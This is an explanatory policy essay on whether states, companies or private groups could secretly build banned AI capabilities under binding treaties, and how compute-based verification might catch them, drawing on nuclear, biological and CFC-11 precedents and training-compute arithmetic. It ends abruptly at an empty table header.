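# Rogue AI development under binding rules, and how such rules could be enforced

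## The argument that rogue development would defeat binding rules

Many researchers, campaigners and lawmakers want binding rules on the most dangerous kinds of AI, meaning laws or treaties that prohibit those they cover from building certain capabilities, or allow it only under supervision. A common objection is that such rules would restrain only those who obey them. A state, a company or a small group could build the banned capability anyway, in secret or somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Rogue development here means building an AI capability in breach of a binding rule or beyond its reach, whoever does it. A covert project is rogue development kept secret from those who enforce the rule. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking any law, so doing so is not in itself rogue development.

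People raise this objection most often about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Several groups that want to ban ASI believe it could kill everyone, so they see a single violation anywhere as a disaster.

### What the rules would measure

Most proposals would regulate AI through hardware. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, and the largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through those chips and buildings. It appeals to regulators because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas.

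The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of that peak would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Data centres hold many different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts of electricity.

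A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Only four name a threshold, and these differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The strictest proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another sets its threshold at 10^25, and two set theirs at 10^27. Three of these four also require monitoring or a licence for smaller runs, in one case from 10^22 FLOP.

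As of December 2026, no binding international limit on training exists. China has extensive AI rules, and some US states require developers to report safety incidents, but no US federal law does, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed in September, is voluntary, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). US export controls are binding. They restrict sales of advanced chips to China and, under a recent addition, Chinese access to such chips through overseas data centres, but they don't limit what lawful owners of chips may train. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*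 (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### The premises

The bluntest statement of the objection is a heading in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*: "If it is outlawed, only outlaws will have it". The text under it predicts that research would migrate to less regulated countries, that China would speed up, and that North Korea, Iran, criminal organisations and terrorists might try in secret. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

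1. The knowledge needed to build the capability spreads.
2. Someone gains by breaking the rule.
3. Enforcers find some violations too late, or never.
4. One success is enough for the harm.

If all four hold, a ban restrains only the compliant. It may even do damage, because the cautious stop and the reckless carry on.

Published AI methods spread freely, but experience of making a very large training run work is much scarcer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the policy group of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, roughly estimates that tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI and that about 70,000 attend the top conferences.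 By its estimate, the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, and the group critical to progress at the frontier probably numbers in the hundreds. Those few hundred people take their experience with them when they move.

The incentive to cheat looks strong if AI is seen, as it usually is, as a source of wealth and power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute that the incentive is strong in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a government that understood the danger would not race to superintelligence, just as it would not start a nuclear war it could not survive. In their view, people who expect cheating are picturing leaders who see, say, a 95 per cent chance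 of riches and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But they accept that some government may see the odds that way, and rogue development needs only one such government with the means to act. Governments have disagreed about less uncertain risks.

Anthropic wrote that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a state can conceal a missile silo, and that the inputs are general-purpose. Supporters of a ban also expect monitoring to miss some hardware. A member of the MIRI Technical Governance Team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the treaty the team has drafted, but stressed that nobody knows. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, while 500,000 in a single working cluster would take about two months. But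 even 10,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, so under the strictest proposal any amount of unmonitored hardware in this range could be enough for a violation.

The last premise, that one success is enough, gives the objection its force. Laws against burglary are worth having even if they only make burglaries less common. Superintelligence would be different if its critics are right. In a November 2025 post on countries that stay outside an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team accepted that a single reckless project could cancel out the sacrifice of every state that had stopped. For lesser dangers, such as models that help criminals break into computers, the damage grows with the number and quality of the models in criminal hands, so a rule that some people evade is still useful. How much evasion is tolerable therefore depends on what the rule is meant to prevent.

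### Two versions of the objection

People draw two conclusions from these premises and often shift between them. The strong version is that no rule can work, while the weak version is that some rogue development will escape any rule and that more will escape over time.

Amodei's January essay makes the strong version of this argument. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped, and with no meaningful way to enforce a deal, he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. His position has since moved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve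 itself, which he would have little reason to do if he thought binding rules could only slow those who obeyed them.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Goldstein (2026) judged China unlikely to join a pause and said that enforcing one would be infeasible without control of the chip supply chain. Supporters of a ban propose exactly that control. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that a prohibition is enforceable because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for producing them, and the biggest data centres use as much power as small cities. If those facts hold, it is wrong to say that no rule could work, but they do not resolve Goldstein's doubt that China would agree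 to one.

The weak version is harder to dismiss, and supporters of a ban mostly accept it. In the same article, Miotti conceded that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence might shrink so far that monitoring becomes impossible, and that terrorists and other small groups might eventually be able to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Why a research ban?* that if powerful AI became trainable on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient today but might not remain so as AI advances.

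Better algorithms are the main cause of the growth. They reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more dangerous each year. How fast this happens is disputed. In a December 2025 analysis, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that "catch-up" progress might cut the compute needed to match what others have already achieved by as much as 60-fold a year.

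### What counts as success

The main reply to the objection is that a rule against rogue development can succeed without stopping every attempt. It succeeds if it delays violations, keeps them small and reveals them in time for someone to act, so the fact that some people will cheat does little to show that the rule would fail.

Delay is the easiest part to quantify. In the discussion of Amodei's January essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter used two estimates from the research group Epoch AI, that the compute in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms add the equivalent of another threefold. If dangerous AI is five years away on those trends, effective compute would grow about 13.5-fold a year, or roughly 450,000-fold by then. If a rule froze the size of the largest run while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, reaching the same point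 would take about twelve years, seven years longer than without the rule.

The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. With tenfold yearly progress, the five years would stretch only to about eight. The pace may be increasing. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. However, a freeze might slow algorithmic research, which needs chips for experiments, and the commenter's calculation leaves that out. Another participant in the discussion expected a slowdown that began now to hold for no more than five to ten years.

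Even if one success is enough in the end, a delay of that length can be worth having, depending on what people do with it. In the September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades would value the extra time much less.

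A law can also slow AI development by people it could never catch. The LessWrong post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* makes this point about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most tasks. Most researchers want to publish, and want their society to regard their work as good or at least harmless. A ban would deny them both, even if a determined person could evade it. This would do little to stop a government programme that has secret laboratories and honours its own researchers, but it would shrink the pool of people willing to join one.

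Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps to a rule, and enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing violations. Inspectors may prove a breach that no government is willing to punish, and a coalition ready to use force may not know where to look. Both contribute to deterrence, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team divides into denial, where the would-be violator expects to fail, and punishment, where it expects to suffer for trying. Denying access to chips works even against a project that nobody has found, but punishment requires identifying the violator.

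### Four kinds of violator

"Rogue actor" covers several kinds of violator with very different resources.

A state that signs an agreement and cheats has money, territory and a security service that can keep its project secret. But it has also given others the right to inspect it, and it may have declared most of its chips when it joined. The usual worry is that China would sign and then start a covert project. Other governments have the same worry about the United States, which has more of the relevant chips and companies.

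A state that never signs a treaty doesn't have to accept inspections under it, so other countries must monitor it from outside and rely on keeping chips from it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team noted that such a state can cause other problems without building anything dangerous itself. It can host research that a signatory wants to move offshore, attract researchers, and undercut firms that bear the cost of compliance. The team proposes a coalition that controls chips and chip factories, rewards countries that join and, as a last resort, disrupts prohibited projects.

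Of the four, a company that breaks national law starts with the most capability, since the leading developers already have the chips, staff and trained models. It is also the most exposed. The government knows where its offices are and can imprison its executives, and thousands of employees may notice that something is wrong. This assumes the government wants to enforce its own law. If it quietly encourages the breach, the case becomes one of a state that signs an agreement and cheats on it.

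A small private group has no territory and few chips, and at present it could not afford a frontier training run, but it has the advantage of obscurity. The weak version of the objection is largely about such groups. As the compute needed for a violation falls, more groups could manage one, and each leaves fewer traces.

In the comments on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's post on covert projects, a reader asked how an agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The reader argued that cartels have great resources, are interested in unusual technology and have proved hard to defeat. After a ban, the reader wrote, they could collect piles of useless chips, and a surprising number of AI researchers would defect to them. A team member called the problem non-trivial but replied that chips would still have a legal market, because the team's treaty would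 let owners keep running today's models on monitored chips. The team member also said that treaty countries would crack down on smuggling, much as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction, and that social pressure and the police would discourage the few people who know how to build frontier AI from joining a cartel.

Neither side estimated how many chips a cartel could get or would need, so the exchange cannot be settled. The weak spot in the reader's case is the assumption that chips would be plentiful, and the reply is right to challenge it. A cartel running 300 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits, in a little over three months, but a run of 10^27 would take more than 250 years. With 50,000 H100s it could finish the larger run in about 19 months, but would also need about 50 megawatts of power. The cartel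 is an awkward example because it lacks legal standing, as a private group does, but has some of a state's assets, including territory where police do not go.

### Three tasks for an enforcement regime

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, turn the quarrel into a set of engineering problems. Their principle is that wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. This yields three tasks, each with its own test of success:

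- **Bring new chips under control.** All newly made chips that could contribute to a violation must end up in monitored facilities.
- **Stop misuse of controlled chips.** No monitored facility may violate the agreement.
- **Find hidden capacity.** Inspectors must locate existing chips outside the system, wherever enough of them sit together to exceed the threshold, and bring them under monitoring or dismantle them.

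If every new chip is accounted for, inspectors need only find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began, and those will eventually wear out. Otherwise, inspectors will have to keep searching indefinitely because new chips can be added to the hidden stock.

Koopmanschap and Barten see a crude fallback for two of the tasks. Only a handful of factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could halt production if tracking broke down. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a monitored data centre were doing, they could have the power cut off. The search for hidden chips has no such fallback, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first as the threshold falls. They estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that detection gets much harder below that size. If someone deliberately hides a facility,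 they cannot rule out that one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. On a logarithmic scale, this overlaps with most of the range that the MIRI team's member guessed would escape detection.

The importance of each of the three tasks also depends on which of the four violators is involved. A company under a working national law has most of its chips in known buildings, so monitoring those buildings matters most. For a state that signs and cheats, the main concern is the chips it never declared. A state that refuses to sign has no monitored facilities, so enforcement depends on controlling new chips and on what its rivals can discover from outside.

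Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and only specialised AI chips, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They also do not specify what governments should do after detection. Controlling chips does not restrict the research that keeps lowering the amount of compute a violator needs.

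## What earlier treaties show about secret violations

States have signed binding bans on weapons and industrial chemicals, and some of them, or firms on their territory, have secretly broken those bans. Some violations lasted for decades and others for a few years. Much of the difference came from whether anyone outside the violator's control could notice.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

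The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The convention entered into force in March 1975 without inspectors.

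By then the Soviet Union had been preparing to break it for more than three years. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) puts its staff at 50,000 or more at its height, with another 15,000 in military facilities.

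Western governments had a strong hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the accident only in 1992. Other governments could voice suspicion, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect.

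Proof came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it publicly in 1992, and in September of that year Russia promised access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then let the talks fail. The violation lasted at least 17 years, and nobody outside Russia can say when it ended, or whether it did, because three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russia has since gone back to officially denying the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The arsenal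 is also in dispute. Davis wrote that missiles carrying plague could have reached other continents before 1985, while Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead.

This is the best historical example for people who say that a ban restrains only those who comply. After the United States gave up its weapons, the Soviet Union built a far larger programme. Without verification, the United States also couldn't prove that it had complied. Davis wrote that Soviet leaders never believed the Americans had really stopped, and Soviet intelligence searched unsuccessfully for two decades for an American programme that did not exist. We can learn little from this case about how well inspections work, since there were none. But it does suggest that tens of thousands of people can keep a secret for 14 years, which weakens the case for expecting whistleblowers to expose a state's covert AI project quickly.

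### Nuclear safeguards, and what Iraq hid from them

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, called safeguards, by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The checks concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb.

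Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the system works. A state first declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, with exceptions such as mines, and sends the IAEA their designs. The operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors then check those accounts against the material by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

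The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection. It can achieve this without measuring every container precisely. If someone has taken material from a fraction *f* of a large stock of containers and inspectors test *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one affected container is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a tenth of the containers are affected, 22 tests give a 90 per cent chance and 29 give 95 per cent. If one in a hundred is affected, a 90 per cent chance takes about 230 tests. But to get a significant quantity from so few containers, a thief has to take a lot from each, and inspectors can detect that with quick, rough measurements of many containers.

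All this works only where inspectors are present. Iraq was a party to the treaty, and the IAEA inspected its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was pursuing parts of its weapons programme in buildings next door to the inspected ones, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US government. Inspectors normally had access only to agreed points within declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had come to treat this as a confrontational step that needed compelling evidence. A state also did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could almost finish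 one in secret without breaking the reporting rule.

Iraq's secret enrichment work began in the early 1980s and continued for most of a decade, until Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council then authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site in the country. Iraq at first denied having any weapon-usable material. The first inspectors found wrecked and empty buildings at Tuwaitha, but at another site, Tarmiya, they noticed an electricity supply that didn't fit Iraq's claim that the site was a transformer factory. Reconnaissance photographs and experts who had worked on the American bomb project of the 1940s helped identify an enrichment method that uses giant magnets. On the second mission, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles driving off with the enrichment equipment.

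In July 1991 Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. But it still held things back, and the IAEA did not learn until August 1995 about a crash programme that Iraq had begun after invading Kuwait. Baker reports that Iraq had planned to use uranium from a safeguarded reactor and gave up after coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed. According to the IAEA (2003), by October 1997 it saw no indication that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of weapon-usable material. Uncovering and dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme had taken more than six years, with powers that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war.

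### The search for undeclared sites

The failure in Iraq led IAEA members to negotiate the Additional Protocol, which the Agency's board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it must report more, including fuel-cycle research and centrifuge manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. It must also let inspectors go, in principle, anywhere in the country to resolve a question. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, and they can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have laboratories look for uranium particles. Adoption is voluntary. In 2021, 132 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, but the IAEA had not yet finished evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities.

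The Agency has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden sites. Baker looked at the four states where the Agency investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. Tips from national intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the fourth state, Iraq, the Agency had its special UN powers. Inspectors still matter because other governments may distrust an intelligence agency's accusation but accept the same finding from an international body.

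Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired them as a member, though North Korea did after leaving. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under the older safeguards agreements, and routine safeguards missed them. Inspection at declared sites probably drove cheating elsewhere, where a state had to build everything again and hide it. That makes a violation slower and more expensive, even when nobody finds it at once. The US–Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles had a similar result. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a forbidden missile, but some years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet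 number before the ban.

When Baker wrote, the Additional Protocol had no known major failure, though he called its ability to detect secret weapons work nearly untested. The Iranian case has since worsened. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the IAEA concluded in May 2025 that three Iranian sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme. Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from that programme at a fourth site from 2009 to 2018, and the Agency began investigating the four sites only in 2019. Accounting at declared sites also depends on the host's cooperation. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran owed the Agency a report on the affected sites and their material, and the Agency had to remind it in November, according to the IAEA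 (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any suspected site in another member state, and inspectors can set out on 12 hours' notice (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Yet no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. A government that requests one has to accuse another state openly, may have to reveal what its spies know, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to measure that. Wasil adds that when the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official investigation by the convention's inspectorate followed. In an AI agreement, a right to inspect any suspicious building would be worth little unless some government was prepared to use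 it.

### CFC-11, a violation that showed up in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer, and manufacturers once used it to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, as later amended, required every country to end production by 2010, with minor exemptions. Governments report their own figures, and the treaty has no inspectors. But scientists measure the gas in the atmosphere at stations around the world, independently of those reports.

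In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although reported production was close to zero. A year later Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, campaigners had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

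The violation went on for about six years before scientists published the evidence, and most of it stopped within roughly a year after that. Both periods were shorter than in the Soviet and Iraqi cases. The violators were also easier to deal with because they were companies breaking their own country's law, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. A government that was itself the violator would have reacted differently. Even so, detection was incomplete, because the stations were too sparse to locate the rest of the increase.

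### How AI differs from fissile material

Atmospheric measurements revealed the CFC-11 violations, and stray particles can reveal uranium enrichment years after it has stopped. Training an AI model leaves no equivalent trace, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the cloth that picks up uranium dust. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat whether the training run inside is lawful or forbidden. Once a run ends, the main evidence of it is in records that the operator controls.

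Nuclear technology and AI both have lawful uses. Nuclear safeguards let the energy industry operate while tracking its material, and compute governance would work in a similar way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and should not be treated as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. That criticism would be fair against a treaty modelled on missile limits, but compute governance is closer to safeguards. Telling permitted use from forbidden use is a harder problem. An inspector can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and reactor fuel falls well short of weapons grade. The chips in a forbidden training run may be identical to those in a permitted one, so an inspector has to learn something about what they are computing, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

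Early detection matters more for AI than for uranium. Inspectors who find 25 kilograms of diverted uranium can take it away, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other machines within hours. Nuclear safeguards work on a timetable of months because turning material into a bomb takes that long. Under the lowest proposed compute limit, 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden training run in days, so a monthly inspection would come too late. Under the highest proposed limit, the same hardware would need years, and inspections on the nuclear timetable would be frequent enough.

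The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, whereas the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is set by physics and stays roughly constant. Critics say that amount is only between a half and an eighth of what the IAEA assumes. Hidden chips, however, don't last as long as hidden uranium, which keeps practically for ever.

Rules on AI would have a clear enforcement advantage over nuclear treaties because there are fewer suppliers to monitor. A handful of companies control the critical steps in making advanced chips. Nuclear inspectors never had such a bottleneck, because uranium mines, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are spread over many countries.

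Baker, who did most of his study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, expresses "qualified optimism". He asks whether rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips would be harder to verify than nuclear agreements have been. He concludes that secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent could all become manageable if two conditions are met. Someone has to develop affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing what their owners are doing. States also have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they can extend quickly, because every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one.

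For the chips, Baker sketches a system much like material accounting, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the matching chips. The sampling formula for uranium containers applies unchanged. But Baker asks whether states have overcome each obstacle before, which is a low bar if a single failure could be fatal. The nuclear system, for example, became strong only after Iraq had come close to a bomb. His study also does not address whether governments would want such a treaty.

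### Why more inspection can make agreement harder

Baker's first condition, checks that protect secrets, addresses a problem that helped defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating in early 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. Every visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, though the two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

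Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects a worse version of the same conflict over AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use the doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access. Better analysis doesn't solve this problem, because software that finds more violations also extracts more secrets from the same data.

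Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how bad the problem gets depends on the technology. Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings and to observe from a distance. Biotechnology is hard on both counts, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon and may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. Daley places large AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but can run permitted and forbidden work on the same machines.

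The usual reply is that better technology can verify compliance without exposing secrets. Cryptographic checks built into chips, for example, might confirm that a run stayed within the rules and reveal nothing else about it. Inspectors have long used cruder versions of this idea. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host country draped soft covers over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker also quotes a 1998 IAEA report that there had been no substantiated leak of safeguards information in almost three decades.

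Daley accepts that such methods help but doubts that they are enough. A cryptographic protocol can limit what one answer reveals, under stated assumptions. A long series of answers might still reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to someone who also has satellite pictures, power data and hiring records. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from stored data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow checking tasks, but Daley considers this far short of doing so for a whole system facing a hostile state. Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to tolerate. Daley proposes giving the inspected country a way to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and having both sides test the methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He expects this to slow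 the circle but not break it.

Nobody has measured the strength of the mechanism he describes, and arms control history contains a large counterexample. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the missile talks that led to the 1972 agreements because it feared espionage, yet it accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range ones in 1991. So fear of spying can be overcome, but in that case it took almost two decades. Scientists also spent about twenty years developing and testing the monitoring methods later used in the comprehensive test ban, and Daley thinks that is too long for AI. Better privacy would also do little to persuade a government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent. Daley concedes that such a government would have no reason to give its rivals warning, and his proposal assumes that neither side is that confident.

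## What a rogue project would need

A rogue AI project needs chips, electricity, algorithms, data, skilled people and money. Most proposals focus on chips, because inspectors can count them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The hard part is deciding how many chips are too many, because the answer changes every year.

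### Chips, electricity and money

Four numbers determine how much compute a training run uses:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The share is often around 40 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, and 90 days is about 7.78 million seconds. Ten thousand H100s running for that long would perform

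10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored facilities, would manage about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in about three months at 40 per cent of peak speed. At that rate, the cluster would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which their draft treaty prohibits training. They calculate two years because they assume 50 per cent of peak speed and a less precise number format that an H100 processes twice as fast. Both calculations cover a single successful run, and a real project also needs compute for experiments.

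The same team estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost about $310 million, not including the building or the network. Running them at 10 megawatts for 90 days would use 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $2 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, and it matters to enforcers mainly because a steady load of that size is hard to conceal. Many governments and large companies could afford the total cost, but few private groups could.

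### Algorithms, data and people

Published algorithms are free, but the leading developers publish less than they used to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 paper on GPT-4, which included almost no comparable detail. New methods now reach outsiders mainly through leaks, employees who change companies, and independent discovery by other teams.

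Text from the internet is easy to collect, but good training data takes much more work to produce. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that better data may account for most of the recent progress that people credit to algorithms. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and machine-generated material, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

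Few people have the experience to contribute to frontier research. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that a government might therefore struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But the Soviet Union concealed a large biological weapons programme for years, so recruitment may not be a reliable warning sign. A state with its own AI industry already has the people, the methods and much of the data, so chips would be its main constraint. A newcomer with the same chips could still fail for lack of experience.

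### Where the thresholds lie

Two laws already use compute thresholds, and both allow developers to cross them but impose duties on those who do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, among other duties.

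The proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, propose the highest limits. The figures for the proposals come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The last two columns apply the formula above, with 90 days, 40 per cent and $31,000 a chip.

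| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | H100s to reach it in 90 days | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
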